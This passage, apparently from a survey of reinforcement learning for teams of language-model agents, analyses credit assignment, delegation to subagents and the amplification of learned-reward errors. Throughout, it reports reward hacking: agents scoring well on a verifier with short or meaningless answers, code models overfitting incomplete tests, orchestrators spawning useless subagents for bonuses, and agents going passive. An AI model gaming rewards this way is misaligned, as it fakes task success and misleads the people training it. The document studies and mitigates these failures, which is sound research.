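where S is 1 if the team succeeds and 0 if it fails. A successful team that uses half its allowance receives 0.875. Failed teams pay no token penalty, because otherwise a team that expected to fail would do better to give up early. Eight teams attempt each problem separately, and the algorithm calculates each team's advantage from the eight rewards. Every token written by any member of the team receives that advantage, so an agent gets credit for a message that helps a teammate submit the right list.

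According to oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese news item about the Hugging Face example, the team's success rate rose from 6.6% over the first five of 75 updates to 82.3% over the last five. Token use fell from about 13,000 per team to about 8,000. The trained team solved 26 of 32 held-out problems. Untrained teams with eight attempts at each problem solved 37.5% and used about 103,000 tokens per problem. The 37.5% rate is roughly what repetition alone would produce, since eight independent attempts with a 6.6% chance each would succeed at least once 42% of the time. Another run, with Hugging Face's training library TRL, reached 60.9% on held-out problems after 50 updates.

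Jha and colleagues trained teams with reinforcement learning for 200 updates and reached 93%. Teams that learned by imitating successful attempts reached 35%. By the end of reinforcement learning, about 80% of teams had settled on a simple convention in which each agent announced its number once to everybody. The prompt contained an example of such an announcement, but the reward did not require one.

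The convention becomes less reliable as the team grows. If an agent has a 90% chance of receiving and correctly recording each number, its chance of collecting all of them is 0.9³, or 73%, in a team of four and 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, in a team of sixteen. The trained agents did better than the alternatives in teams of up to twelve, but struggled in teams of sixteen. Each training method was run only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

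### Comparing groups of joint replies

The number-sharing agents are copies of one model. MAGRPO, the algorithm of Liu, Liang and colleagues, trains a separate model for each agent. For each task:

1. Every agent writes G replies to its own instructions.
2. The algorithm combines the agents' first replies into one joint action, their second replies into another, and so on.
3. Each joint action receives a shared reward. If the conversation has several turns, the algorithm adds the later rewards to get a return R₉ for attempt g.
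4. The advantage of attempt g is R₉ minus the average return of the group. Each agent makes its own reply more or less probable in proportion to this advantage.

Unlike GRPO, MAGRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, and it uses neither clipping nor a KL penalty.

All the agents in an attempt receive the same advantage, so a good helper function gets a negative advantage if the other agent's program is broken. When a task has only one turn and the tests take little compute, designers could reduce this problem by running every helper with every program. Each helper's score would then be averaged over G partners instead of depending on one, without the models generating more text.

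The framework allows a learned reward model, but the experiments used specified rewards. In one writing task, two agents each summarised the same Reddit post, one briefly and one in detail. The reward was a formula that scored the summaries' lengths, shared vocabulary and use of transition words. The trained pair earned 94.5% of the maximum reward, and a single, larger untrained model earned 36.7%. Most of the difference came from the lengths, which the single model had not been trained to produce. The agents learned to score well on the formula, but it did not measure whether their summaries were accurate.

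The coding experiments are more informative because unit tests check whether the program works. One agent writes a helper function while the other writes the main function, and neither sees the other's code. The reward gives points first for correct structure, then for valid syntax, then for passed tests, and finally for a main function that uses the helper properly. The table gives the percentage of tests passed on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and on CoopHumanEval, which the researchers built from problems that can be divided.

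| Team | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Two untrained models with 3 billion each | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| The same two after MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| The same two after MAGRPO, several turns with error messages | 68.4 | 75.0 |

Untrained agents performed worse when they divided the work, but training more than made up for this on problems suited to division. The multi-turn version received error messages that the single model did not, so the one-turn version is the fairer comparison. The one-turn version did better than the single model on CoopHumanEval and worse on HumanEval.

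The agents also learned different ways of dividing the work. Sometimes the main agent split the problem and left part of it to the helper, which was efficient but more likely to cause errors. More often the main agent was conservative and wrote backup code in case the helper was wrong. Writing backup code resembles the third action in the climbing game, which never earns a very low reward, whatever the partner does, although the best joint policy requires the agents to rely on each other.

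Dr. MAS, another method that compares groups of attempts, changes how the algorithm normalises advantages when agents have different roles. It calculates a separate mean and standard deviation for each agent:

Aᵢ = ( Rᵢ − μᵢ ) / σᵢ

Suppose a solver's returns average 0.8 and a critic's average 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two agents contribute equally many samples, the pooled mean is 0.5 and the pooled standard deviation is 0.32. A solver's reply with a return of 0.7 then has an advantage of +0.63, although it is below the solver's average. If the advantage is computed from the solver's returns alone, it is −1. Computing statistics separately for each agent makes no difference if every agent acts once in every attempt and all share one return, because their statistics are then identical. It matters when agents have different rewards or when some of them act only in certain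 attempts.

The method works with specified or learned rewards, but dividing by a small standard deviation is risky when the reward is learned. If an agent's replies are about equally good and a verifier's scores differ by 0.01 because of noise, normalisation turns that noise into advantages as large as any other agent's.

### A trained verifier as the reward

*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) trains a team on a learned reward. The agents debate over several turns. Each agent first answers a question alone, then revises its answer after reading the others', and a majority vote decides the final result. The questions come from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and ANLI, where the task is to judge whether one passage of text follows from another.

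The reward comes from a verifier, a language model with an extra output layer that estimates the probability that a solution will end in the correct answer, given the question and the part of the solution written so far. To train it on GSM8K, the researchers generated 100 solutions to each of 7,463 questions and kept 20 correct and 20 incorrect ones per question, adding more where either kind was too rare. They labelled the solutions using the known final answers and trained the verifier with a cross-entropy loss, the same loss used for reward models fitted to comparisons. Its accuracy was 91% on GSM8K and 92% on ANLI.

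Training the verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions means that its score no longer estimates the probability that a solution is correct. If the model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, a solution with no features that indicate whether it is correct should score 0.9, but this verifier would give it 0.5. The verifier can still rank different answers to the same question correctly, and training depends mostly on that ranking.

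Since an early answer may be useful to the others even if it is wrong, Park and colleagues also give it credit for later answers. Let vᵢ(t) be the verifier's score for agent i's answer in turn t, and v̄(t) the average score of all the agents in that turn. In a debate of T turns, the influence-aware reward for agent i's answer in turn t is the expected value of

[ vᵢ(t) + γ v̄(t + 1) + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗ v̄(T) ] / [ 1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗ ]

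Suppose γ = 1, an agent's first answer scores 0.2, and the team's answers average 0.7 in the second turn and 0.9 in the third. The first answer's reward is then (0.2 + 0.7 + 0.9)/3 = 0.6, even if the teammates would have improved without it. A difference reward would compare the later scores with those that would have followed a different first answer, but that would require running more debates.

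The agents train with a multi-agent version of PPO that treats each token as an action. Each agent has a separate policy and critic for each turn. To save memory, each policy and critic is a small set of extra weights on one shared base model, with less than 0.2% as many parameters as the base model. An agent receives its reward at the last token of its answer, and a KL penalty at every token keeps its policy near the original model. In the last turn, an agent's reward depends only on its own answer, so the agents' rewards are similar but not identical, and the debate is not strictly a Dec-POMDP.

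In the main experiments, Park and colleagues trained two agents and tested teams of three, using a model with about 3 billion parameters. They also tested each trained team on the dataset it had not trained on. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in those tests.

| Test | Team | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Untrained | 67.7 | 68.8 | 64.0 |
| GSM8K | Trained on ANLI | 67.7 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
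| ANLI | Untrained | 48.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| ANLI | Trained on GSM8K | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 |

By the third turn, discussion had lowered the untrained teams' accuracy but raised the trained teams' accuracy by 4.3 points on GSM8K and 2.5 on ANLI, compared with their first answers. With 1,319 and 1,200 test questions, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.2 to 1.4 points, so the gain on ANLI is only weak evidence. The improvement apparently did not come from better knowledge of the subject, because the models trained for the later turns scored 60.4% and 61.1% on GSM8K without discussion, against 60.9% for the original model.

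It is less clear that the agents learned to discuss. Their prompts for later turns include the verifier's score for every earlier answer, so an agent could improve by learning to copy the answer with the highest score. A useful control would skip the discussion and select the first-turn answer that the verifier rates highest.

Park and colleagues tested imitation by generating 12,800 debates with untrained models, keeping the best 1,280 and training the model to reproduce them. The trained model was about 11 points less accurate than the untrained model in both the second and third turns.

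They also tried bonuses for particular changes of answer. One was a bonus for switching to the correct answer when the majority already had it, with an equal penalty for switching away. With this bonus, the share of such corrections minus the share of such mistakes rose from 17.6% to 19.2%. They report a 2.57% improvement from a similar bonus for correcting an answer when the majority was wrong. But the proportions they give imply a difference of 6.81% without that bonus and 6.78% with it, so there was no improvement.

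The learned verifier did not work as a reward on its own. The agents learned to score well with very short answers, repeated phrases or, on ANLI, meaningless text. The researchers added fixed penalties for several of these and a separate check for reasoning, so the final reward was only partly learned.

### Why a fixed partner can teach an agent to work alone

Park and colleagues use a small game to argue that the agents must train together. Two agents play for two turns. In each turn an agent can contribute a partial idea, which earns c, or answer alone, which earns the larger amount d. If both contribute in the first turn, their ideas combine and each agent earns 1 in the second turn. Otherwise, each agent's best choice in the second turn is to answer alone for d.

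Suppose the partner is fixed and contributes with probability p. An agent that contributes in the first turn expects c + p + (1 − p)d over the two turns, while one that answers alone gets 2d. Contributing is therefore better if

p(1 − d) > d − c

With d = 0.5 and c = 0.3, contributing earns more than answering alone only if the partner contributes more than 40% of the time. If the partner contributes 30% of the time, contributing earns 0.95 and answering alone earns 1, so the agent learns to answer alone, even though both agents would earn 1.3 if both contributed. Row 1 of the climbing game has the same problem because it is worth choosing only if agent 2 plays column 1 often enough.

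Training both agents helps only sometimes. Park and colleagues analyse agents that receive a small bonus for keeping their choices random, and let that bonus shrink to zero. The agents converge to contributing if

1 > 3d − 2c

which is the condition that the proof supports, although the statement of the result in the paper has c and d the wrong way round in this expression. It is equivalent to requiring that the threshold for p be below 50%. With d = 0.6 and c = 0.3 the threshold is 75%, so two agents that train together also learn to answer alone, although they would do better if both contributed.

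In the two-turn game, joint training has no advantage over training with a fixed partner that contributes at least half the time, because whenever the jointly trained agents would learn to contribute, so would an agent with that partner. The case for joint training is stronger in longer games. Park and colleagues computed solutions for 10 and 20 turns with randomly chosen rewards and different numbers of contributions needed for success. Agents that adapted to each other contributed much more often in the first turn than agents whose partner contributed a fixed 50%, 60% or 70% of the time.

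The argument is against training with an uncooperative partner, but a frozen partner can be cooperative. If it already does its part reliably, the best response is to cooperate with it.

### Training every agent or freezing some

This distinction matters when a main agent divides a task among subagents. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a large model that Moonshot AI trained to work this way. Its main agent, the orchestrator, creates subagents, assigns each a subtask and combines their results. Training updates only the orchestrator. The subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator receives their outputs as observations.

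The Kimi Team gives two reasons for freezing the subagents. Credit is ambiguous, because a subagent may have made a mistake even when the final answer is correct, or done good work even when it is wrong. Training all the agents together can also be unstable. Freezing the subagents removes the non-stationarity caused by their learning, but the orchestrator then learns at most a best response to those particular subagents and cannot correct their weaknesses.

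The orchestrator's reward has an outcome term for the quality of the final solution and two specified bonuses for using subagents. The Kimi Team trains K2.5 with both verifiable rewards and a learned reward model, so the outcome term may be specified or learned, depending on the task. In searches that need many pieces of information, the swarm raised the F1 score from 72.8% for a single agent to 79.0%, and took up to 4.5 times less time. F1 combines the share of required items found with the share of answers that were right. These results support using subagents, but they don't show whether frozen subagents work better than trained ones.

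Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *From Delegation to Coordination* for deep research, in which agents answer difficult questions by searching the web. They object that frozen subagents can't adapt to the main agent's instructions. If designers use the updated model in both roles, the main agent also has to work with subagents unlike those it trained with. But giving every agent the same advantage has the fault that the Kimi Team describes. It reinforces misleading reports in successful attempts and discourages useful ones in failed attempts.

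Their method, LEAD-RL, trains the main agent and subagents together and uses a judge to filter the credit. A large language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has two separate tasks:

- It compares the team's final answer with a known reference answer. This gives the team reward, which is 1 or 0.
- It labels each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. It sees the question, the reference answer, the subagent's assignment and the evidence the subagent found, but not the team's final answer. If its confidence in a helpful or harmful label is below 0.8, the report counts as neutral.

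The team reward is therefore a specified answer check that a model carries out, while the credit depends on the model's judgement. If A is the team's advantage, a subagent receives

- max(A, 0) for a helpful report
- A for a neutral report
- min(A, 0) for a harmful report

The algorithm then divides this by the number of subagents that still have a non-zero advantage, so that creating more subagents does not make the total update larger.

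If one of four attempts at a question succeeds, the successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. A harmful report in the successful attempt gets 0 instead of 1.73, and a helpful report in a failed attempt gets 0 instead of −0.58. The filter therefore avoids penalizing helpful reports in failed attempts but never reinforces them. If all four attempts fail, the agents learn nothing from the question, however good some of the reports were.

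Wu and colleagues compared four versions on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. The three versions with reinforcement learning started from the same model, which had already learned from example searches. The last column counts the steps on the longest path, which are the main agent's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Helpful reports (%) | Harmful reports (%) | Steps |
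|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.5 | 27.1 | 12.9 | 403 |
| Main agent only | 70.4 | 27.4 | 11.2 | 422 |
| All agents, shared credit | 71.0 | 21.2 | 13.8 | 323 |
| All agents, filtered credit (LEAD-RL) | 73.5 | 31.5 | 9.9 | 244 |

When all the agents received the same credit, training them all was hardly more accurate than freezing the subagents. The filter added 2.5 points, which suggests that the Kimi Team was right about ambiguous credit, but that freezing is not the only remedy. But LEAD-RL is only 1 point more accurate than the starting model, so its clearest benefit is that it takes 39% fewer steps. Wu and colleagues suggest that better reports made follow-up searches unnecessary, but they did not test this. The counts of helpful and harmful reports are weaker evidence because they depend on the same kind of judgement that guided training.

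The full training raised the model's accuracy from 58.0% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the gain came before reinforcement learning, when the model learned from the example searches. Designers with little computing power could therefore start with good examples and frozen subagents. Training the subagents too is worthwhile if their reports are the main weakness and a judge can assess those reports reliably, which is easier when reference answers exist.

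### Agents that stop contributing

A language model can stop contributing to its team because contributing brings it no reward. When Jha and colleagues rewarded each number-sharing agent only for its own submission of a correct list, the success rate was 13% instead of 93%. An agent's own number helps only its teammates, so sending it uses tokens and brings the agent no reward. As training continued, more agents waited to read the others' numbers before sending their own, and many never sent theirs. A shared reward removes this incentive to stay silent.

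Individual rewards did no detectable harm in a second task, where agents searched separate copies of a maze and could tell each other which branches were empty. Jha and colleagues explain that any agent can find the exit alone and benefits from its teammates' reports. An agent gains nothing by sending a report, but these agents may have continued to send them because they began with demonstrations that included messages.

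A shared reward does not always lead every agent to contribute. In ReMA, one agent plans and checks the reasoning while another carries out the steps. They take turns, use the same model with different instructions, and share a specified reward for a correct final answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that after training, the second agent often wrote nothing or merely summarised the planner's text, leaving the planner to do almost all the work.

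To measure each agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to that agent's message and recorded how much the probabilities for the next message changed, using KL divergence. A value near zero means the message had almost no influence. In the untrained system, both agents had substantial influence. After ReMA training, the second agent's influence was much smaller than the planner's.

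Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. This is only three problems, so the loss of influence is the stronger evidence. An instruction not to give trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6% and restored some of the second agent's influence.

Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the way ReMA's training objective divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns. If a two-turn attempt and a four-turn attempt have the same positive advantage, each turn of the two-turn attempt gets half of it, while each turn of the four-turn attempt gets a quarter. Attempts with a passive agent tended to have fewer turns early in training, so the objective may have favoured them.

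The explanation is incomplete. The researchers write that a short attempt also receives a smaller penalty when it fails, but the same division makes its penalty per turn larger. The objective therefore favours short successes and long failures, and the net effect depends on which kind of attempt is more common among passive teams. Removing the division reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, so the division can be only part of the cause.

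The full method, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and adds credit for messages that influence the next one. An estimate of influence from a single message is noisy, so the method averages over messages with similar meanings across attempts. It also trains the second agent to discard its earlier work and restart when that work is misleading. Accuracy rose to 78.4%, or 17 more problems than the untrained system solved. However, a convincing mistake also changes what comes next, so an influential message isn't always useful. The reward for the final answer has to discourage such mistakes. The judge in LEAD-RL addresses them more directly by checking whether a report is accurate.

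The two tasks also differ in how much the team needs each agent. In the number task, a silent agent makes success almost impossible, and a shared reward was enough to keep every agent contributing. In ReMA, the planner can often solve the problem without help, so the team does nearly as well when its partner is passive. If a single agent trained with the same amount of computation does equally well, designers may not need a team.

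### Subagents created only for a bonus

An orchestrator can also avoid teamwork by doing all the work itself. The Kimi Team calls this serial collapse and counters it with a bonus for creating subagents. But the bonus encourages the opposite fault, spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator creates many subagents without dividing the task usefully. If each subagent earned a bonus of 0.02 and a correct answer earned 1, fifty useless subagents would earn as much as a correct answer.

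The Kimi Team therefore added another bonus for subtasks that the subagents complete. The reward for a solution y to task x is

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

where r_parallel rewards the creation of subagents, r_finish rewards completed subtasks and r_perf rewards the quality of the solution. The second bonus makes it unprofitable to create subagents that cannot finish their work, but an orchestrator could still collect it by assigning trivial subtasks. During training, the Kimi Team gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so only the quality of the solution counts at the end.

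It also limits the number of steps on the longest path instead of the total number. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to create three subagents, which then take 10, 12 and 40 steps. This counts as 41 steps, although the agents took 63 in all. Dividing the same work into parts of 20, 21 and 21 steps would reduce the count to 22, so the limit encourages an even division of the work. It does not discourage the orchestrator from creating a useless subagent, however, because a subagent that finishes before the slowest one does not change the count.

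LEAD-RL uses no bonus for parallel work, but its agents still did more in parallel after training. The ratio of total steps to steps on the longest path rose from 1.35 to 1.71. The bonus may have been unnecessary for avoiding serial collapse because the starting model had already learned to delegate. For designers who can obtain examples of good delegation, training a model on them first is simpler than adding a bonus and then having to prevent its misuse.

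## How errors in a fixed reward model grow

If the designers fit a reward model once and leave it unchanged while the agents train, its errors stay the same size but matter more as training goes on, because the agents learn to take the joint actions that the model overrates. The damage depends on the largest errors the agents can reach, which a low average error on the labelled data does little to limit.

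### From reward errors to return errors

Mu and colleagues prove a bound on the damage for MAGPIE, which adds up one learned reward per agent. Suppose each agent's model is within εᵣ of that agent's correct reward for every state and joint action. With n agents, the summed reward is wrong by at most nεᵣ at each step, so the return of any joint policy is wrong by at most

nεᵣ (1 + γ + γ² + …) = nεᵣ / (1 − γ)

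Let π be a Nash equilibrium for the learned return Ĵ, and let π′ be the joint policy after one agent has changed its own policy. That agent's effect on the true return J splits into three parts:

J(π′) − J(π) = [ J(π′) − Ĵ(π′) ] + [ Ĵ(π′) − Ĵ(π) ] + [ Ĵ(π) − J(π) ]

The middle part is never positive, because no agent can raise the learned return by deviating from π. The other two parts are each at most nεᵣ/(1 − γ), so no agent can gain more than 2nεᵣ/(1 − γ) in true return by deviating.

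With three agents, εᵣ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 2 × 3 × 0.01/0.01 = 6. If each agent's reward lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 300, so a deviation gains at most 2% of the maximum. This share is 2εᵣ for any number of agents. A larger team raises it only by making a small εᵣ harder to achieve.

The weak point of the bound is its assumption that the error is small on every joint action. Mu and colleagues take this assumption from their earlier theorem, but that theorem limits only the average squared error over the kinds of segments the teachers compared. For N comparisons, the theorem guarantees at best that this average falls in proportion to 1/√N. The typical error is the square root of the average, so halving the typical error could take 16 times as many comparisons, rather than the 4 times assumed in the bound.

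A reward model with a small average error can also be very wrong about a rare joint action. If one joint action makes up 1 in 10,000 recorded steps and an agent's model is wrong about it by 1, the root-mean-square error can still be only 0.01. If the team learns to take this joint action at every step, its learned return is wrong by 100. Similarly, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) note in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a learned simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly.

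The bound also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Even with no error at all, the cells worth 11 and 7 in the climbing game both satisfy it. If an algorithm found the joint policy with the highest learned return, the same three-part argument would put that policy's true return within 2nεᵣ/(1 − γ) of the team optimum, but most training algorithms aren't guaranteed to find it. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is the sum of what the teachers reward, so the bound doesn't cover anything the designers care about that every teacher ignores.

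### Two wrong entries in the climbing game

In the climbing game, a single wrong entry in the reward model can make the team lose one point or its entire payoff. At row 2 and column 2 the team earns 7, and agent 2's best alternative, column 3, would earn it 6. Suppose the reward model is correct except that it assigns 7.1 to row 2 and column 3, an error of 1.1. Agent 2 then switches to column 3, agent 1 has no reason to leave row 2, and the team settles at a true payoff of 6, one point lower than before.

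The equilibrium worth 11 withstands much larger errors than the one worth 7. An agent that deviates alone from the equilibrium worth 11 loses at least 11 points, so errors of less than 5.5 in every cell cannot make deviating attractive. For the equilibrium worth 7, the limit is 0.5.

Now suppose nobody labelled the cell in row 1, column 3, and the model predicts a reward of 12 there when the true reward is 0. This cell becomes the learned optimum. The cell worth 11 is no longer an equilibrium of the learned table, because agent 2 can get 12 by moving from column 1 to column 3. The agents also reach the wrong cell easily. Random play early in training leads both to their third actions, as it does with the correct table, and agent 1 can then get a predicted reward of 12 by switching to row 1. The team earns 0 instead of the 7 it would have reached with correct rewards.

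Underrating a cell does less harm here. If the model scored the cell worth 11 too low, the agents could still get 7.

Labels with unilateral coverage of the cell with a reward of 11 would have included row 1 with column 3 and revealed this error, but they would not have covered row 3 with column 2, which also has a reward of 0. A learner that maximises the estimated reward needs accurate estimates everywhere, unlike the cautious central learner, which uses the lowest return consistent with the data.

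### Why searching over joint actions favours errors

The more joint actions the agents can choose from, the larger the biggest error among them is likely to be. Suppose the model's errors on m joint actions are Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For any t > 0,

exp( t · E[largest error] ) ≤ E[ exp( t · largest error ) ] ≤ m · exp( t²σ²/2 )

The second step holds because the exponential of the largest error cannot exceed the sum of the exponentials of all the errors. Taking logarithms and choosing the best t gives an upper limit of σ√(2 ln m). With n agents and k actions each, m = kⁿ, so

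E[largest error] ≤ σ√(2n ln k)

For k = 5, the limit σ√(2n ln k) is 1.79σ with one agent and 3.59σ with four. If the errors are independent, the actual averages are about 1.16σ and 3.1σ. The same limit applies to the average loss in true reward from choosing the joint action with the highest learned reward instead of the best one.

*QSIM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states this bound for errors in a team's estimated values, where Q-learning's maximum over joint actions also causes overestimation. In experiments, *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2021) found this overestimation severe enough in cooperative teams to make learning diverge. A team that trains on a learned reward can suffer from both kinds of error, because it maximises estimated values that already contain the reward model's mistakes.

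How much the errors grow depends on how common very large errors are. If errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the largest of m independent errors averages ε(m − 1)/(m + 1), a formula that *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (2025) uses for a single agent's value estimates. This average is 0.67ε for one agent with five actions and 0.997ε for four such agents, which have 625 joint actions. It can never exceed ε.

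Gaussian errors have no upper limit, but they do not by themselves make optimisation harmful. If true rewards are also Gaussian and vary as much as the errors, half of a high learned reward is real on average. Choosing behaviour with a higher learned reward then still raises the true reward, but by less than the model predicts. For the true reward to fall, the errors must be more extreme than Gaussian errors or depend on behaviour in a way that favours worse behaviour. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as extreme values become more common in the errors than in the true goal, strong optimisation becomes first useless and then harmful.

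Correlation between errors usually makes the largest one smaller. In the extreme case, the model adds the same constant everywhere, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the ranking is then correct and optimisation does no harm. If the errors for any two joint actions have correlation ρ, the expected largest error is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75, it falls from 3.59σ to 1.79σ for four agents.

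Other correlations make errors easier to find. Suppose a reward model overrates a cook who stands near the pot, whatever the partner does, and the whole error is a sum of such terms, one for each agent. With four agents, five actions each and the same overall σ, the largest error averages 2.3σ, compared with 3.1σ when errors are independent across joint actions. But each agent can find its own part of the error without coordination, whereas an isolated error on one joint action may require all four to change at once. Real reward models often have such systematic errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes single language models that learn to write longer or more agreeable answers because their reward models score such answers higher.

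### Measurements of overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurement on single language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed reward model in place of human judges, so they could compute a "true" score as well as the learned one. As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias summarise the result in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the true score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, then fell as the policy moved further away.

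Aouad and colleagues studied how the peak true score depends on the number of comparisons, M. They used a model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, then fitted smaller reward models to the labels. For each new prompt, each reward model picked the answer it scored highest from up to 8,192 candidates. The peak rose linearly with √ln M, which increases by only 40% when M goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted almost as well, but M and √M fitted much worse. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

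In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a language model to write programs, using an incomplete set of tests as the reward. Its pass rate on those tests rose to 86%, but its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% after about 100 steps and then fell to 12%. The faulty reward was specified rather than learned, so the result shows that optimising an exploitable reward can sharply reduce performance on the intended task, but it doesn't show how often learned rewards are exploitable.

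Which error a policy finds first depends partly on how often the policy already triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained single language models on the verdicts of judge models. The first error a model exploited was the one with the highest product of two rates: how often the model produced the faulty answer before training, and how often the judge accepted it. If teams behave in the same way, they will tend to first find errors that one agent can trigger alone. If two agents independently take the actions needed to trigger an error 1% of the time each, both actions occur together only once in 10,000 attempts on average, compared with once in 100 for an error that needs just one of them.

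These measurements all concern single models, and the evidence for teams is less direct. Liu, Li and colleagues, who trained pairs of language models on comparisons, also trained them on the true reward. They used MAGRPO, which compares groups of attempts, and an actor-critic method with a central critic. The table gives final results under the true criteria, in per cent.

| | Untrained | MAGRPO, true reward | MAGRPO, learned reward | Central critic, true reward | Central critic, learned reward |
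|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary score | 22.9 | 93.5 | 86.3 | 95.2 | 23.9 |
| Code tests passed | 50.0 | 71.3 | 61.0 | 75.2 | 46.5 |
| Correct function calls | 12.8 | 43.8 | 22.7 | 53.4 | 7.2 |
| Travel plans without basic errors | 66.2 | 76.2 | 70.5 | 84.3 | 37.5 |

The central critic was better than MAGRPO on every task with the true reward but far worse with the learned one, and on three tasks the trained team did worse than untrained agents. The researchers suggest that a critic fitted to an imperfect reward adds errors of its own. Results on a benchmark with known rewards can therefore be a poor guide to which algorithm works best with a learned reward.

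For the learned rewards in the table, the researchers kept adding comparisons during training. With one fixed set of comparisons, MAGRPO also ended below the untrained agents on three tasks. These final scores show that training on a learned reward can leave a team performing worse than before training, but they don't show whether its true return first rose and then fell. The fixed set kept only 16 comparisons, so that reward model may have been poor from the start.

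### KL penalties for a team

If reward errors do more damage when agents optimise harder, designers can reduce the damage by limiting the optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for this with a single agent. Unless the learned reward contains an enormous amount of information about the true one, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the learned reward does worse than a policy that ignores it. A sufficiently limited agent can still gain from the same learned reward.

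The climbing game shows how a KL penalty does this. Take the reward model that gives 12 to row 1 with column 3, and let agent 1 always play row 1. Agent 2 starts from a reference policy that plays column 1 with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.05 each. The policy that maximises the learned return minus β times the KL divergence gives each column a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp( learned reward / β )

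| | Probability of column 3 | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 5% | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| β = 10 | 6% | 11.0 | 10.3 |
| β = 1 | 13% | 11.1 | 9.6 |
| β = 0.2 | 89% | 11.9 | 1.2 |
| No penalty | 100% | 12.0 | 0.0 |

Under a strong penalty, agent 2 gives up column 2, which the model correctly scores at −30, but does not move far towards column 3. As the penalty weakens, agent 2 starts to exploit the small difference between 12 and 11. The learned return rises all the way down the table, so the designers cannot use it to decide where to stop.

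With several agents, the designers have to add up the divergences. If the agents act independently under both the trained and the reference policies, the probability of a joint action is a product of individual probabilities. The logarithm turns this into a sum, so

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₙ

If four agents each drift 5 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) from their reference policies, they have drifted 20 nats jointly. Aouad and colleagues prove that, if rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a policy within K nats of one that ignores the reward can gain at most σ√(2K). By the same argument, if the reward model's errors under the reference policy are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a policy can exploit at most 3.2σ of error at 5 nats and 6.3σ at 20. Keeping the same allowance per agent when going from one agent to four therefore doubles the limit.

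This agrees with the largest-error calculation. An agent that starts with five equally likely actions and settles on one of them drifts by ln 5, or 1.61 nats. Four such agents together drift by 6.44 nats, and σ√(2 × 6.44) is again 3.59σ.

The number of labels is a rough guide to how large the joint allowance should be. Aouad and colleagues analyse a model in which M comparisons can support a gain of at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. Divergence beyond about ln(1 + 2pM) nats cannot raise this limit, though it can expose the policy to more errors. If a joint action counts as one response, 10,000 comparisons justify at most 9.9 nats for the whole team, or about 2.5 for each of four agents. The theory assumes independent Gaussian rewards, so these figures are a starting point for tuning and not a safe limit.

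Separate penalties for each agent can also miss a lack of coordination. Suppose the recordings are split evenly between the cells worth 11 and 7. If each agent independently copies its own recorded actions, the individual divergences are zero, but the agents sometimes choose mismatched actions. These mismatches never occur in the recordings, so the joint divergence is infinite. The density penalty of Zhang and colleagues can detect them only if the imitation policy it uses models the joint action.

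### Ensembles of reward models

A KL penalty restrains the agents equally whether the reward model is right or wrong about a new behaviour. An ensemble is meant to distinguish these two cases. The designers fit several reward models with different starting weights or training data, and train the agents on the models' average or lowest output. Suppose five models score row 1 with column 3 at 12, 3, −4, 1 and 6, because none of them was trained on a label for it. The average is 3.6 and the lowest is −4, so the cell no longer looks better than the one worth 11.

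This fails when the models share an error. If each has errors of size σ and any two have a correlation of ρ, the average of m models has an error of

σ√( ρ + (1 − ρ)/m )

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the error only to 0.77σ, and no number of models reduces it below 0.71σ. Models that learn from the same labels and start from the same language model are likely to share errors. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) raises a similar concern about verifiers from the same model family as the agents. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles whose members differed in small sets of added weights resisted exploitation better than those whose members differed only in a final layer.

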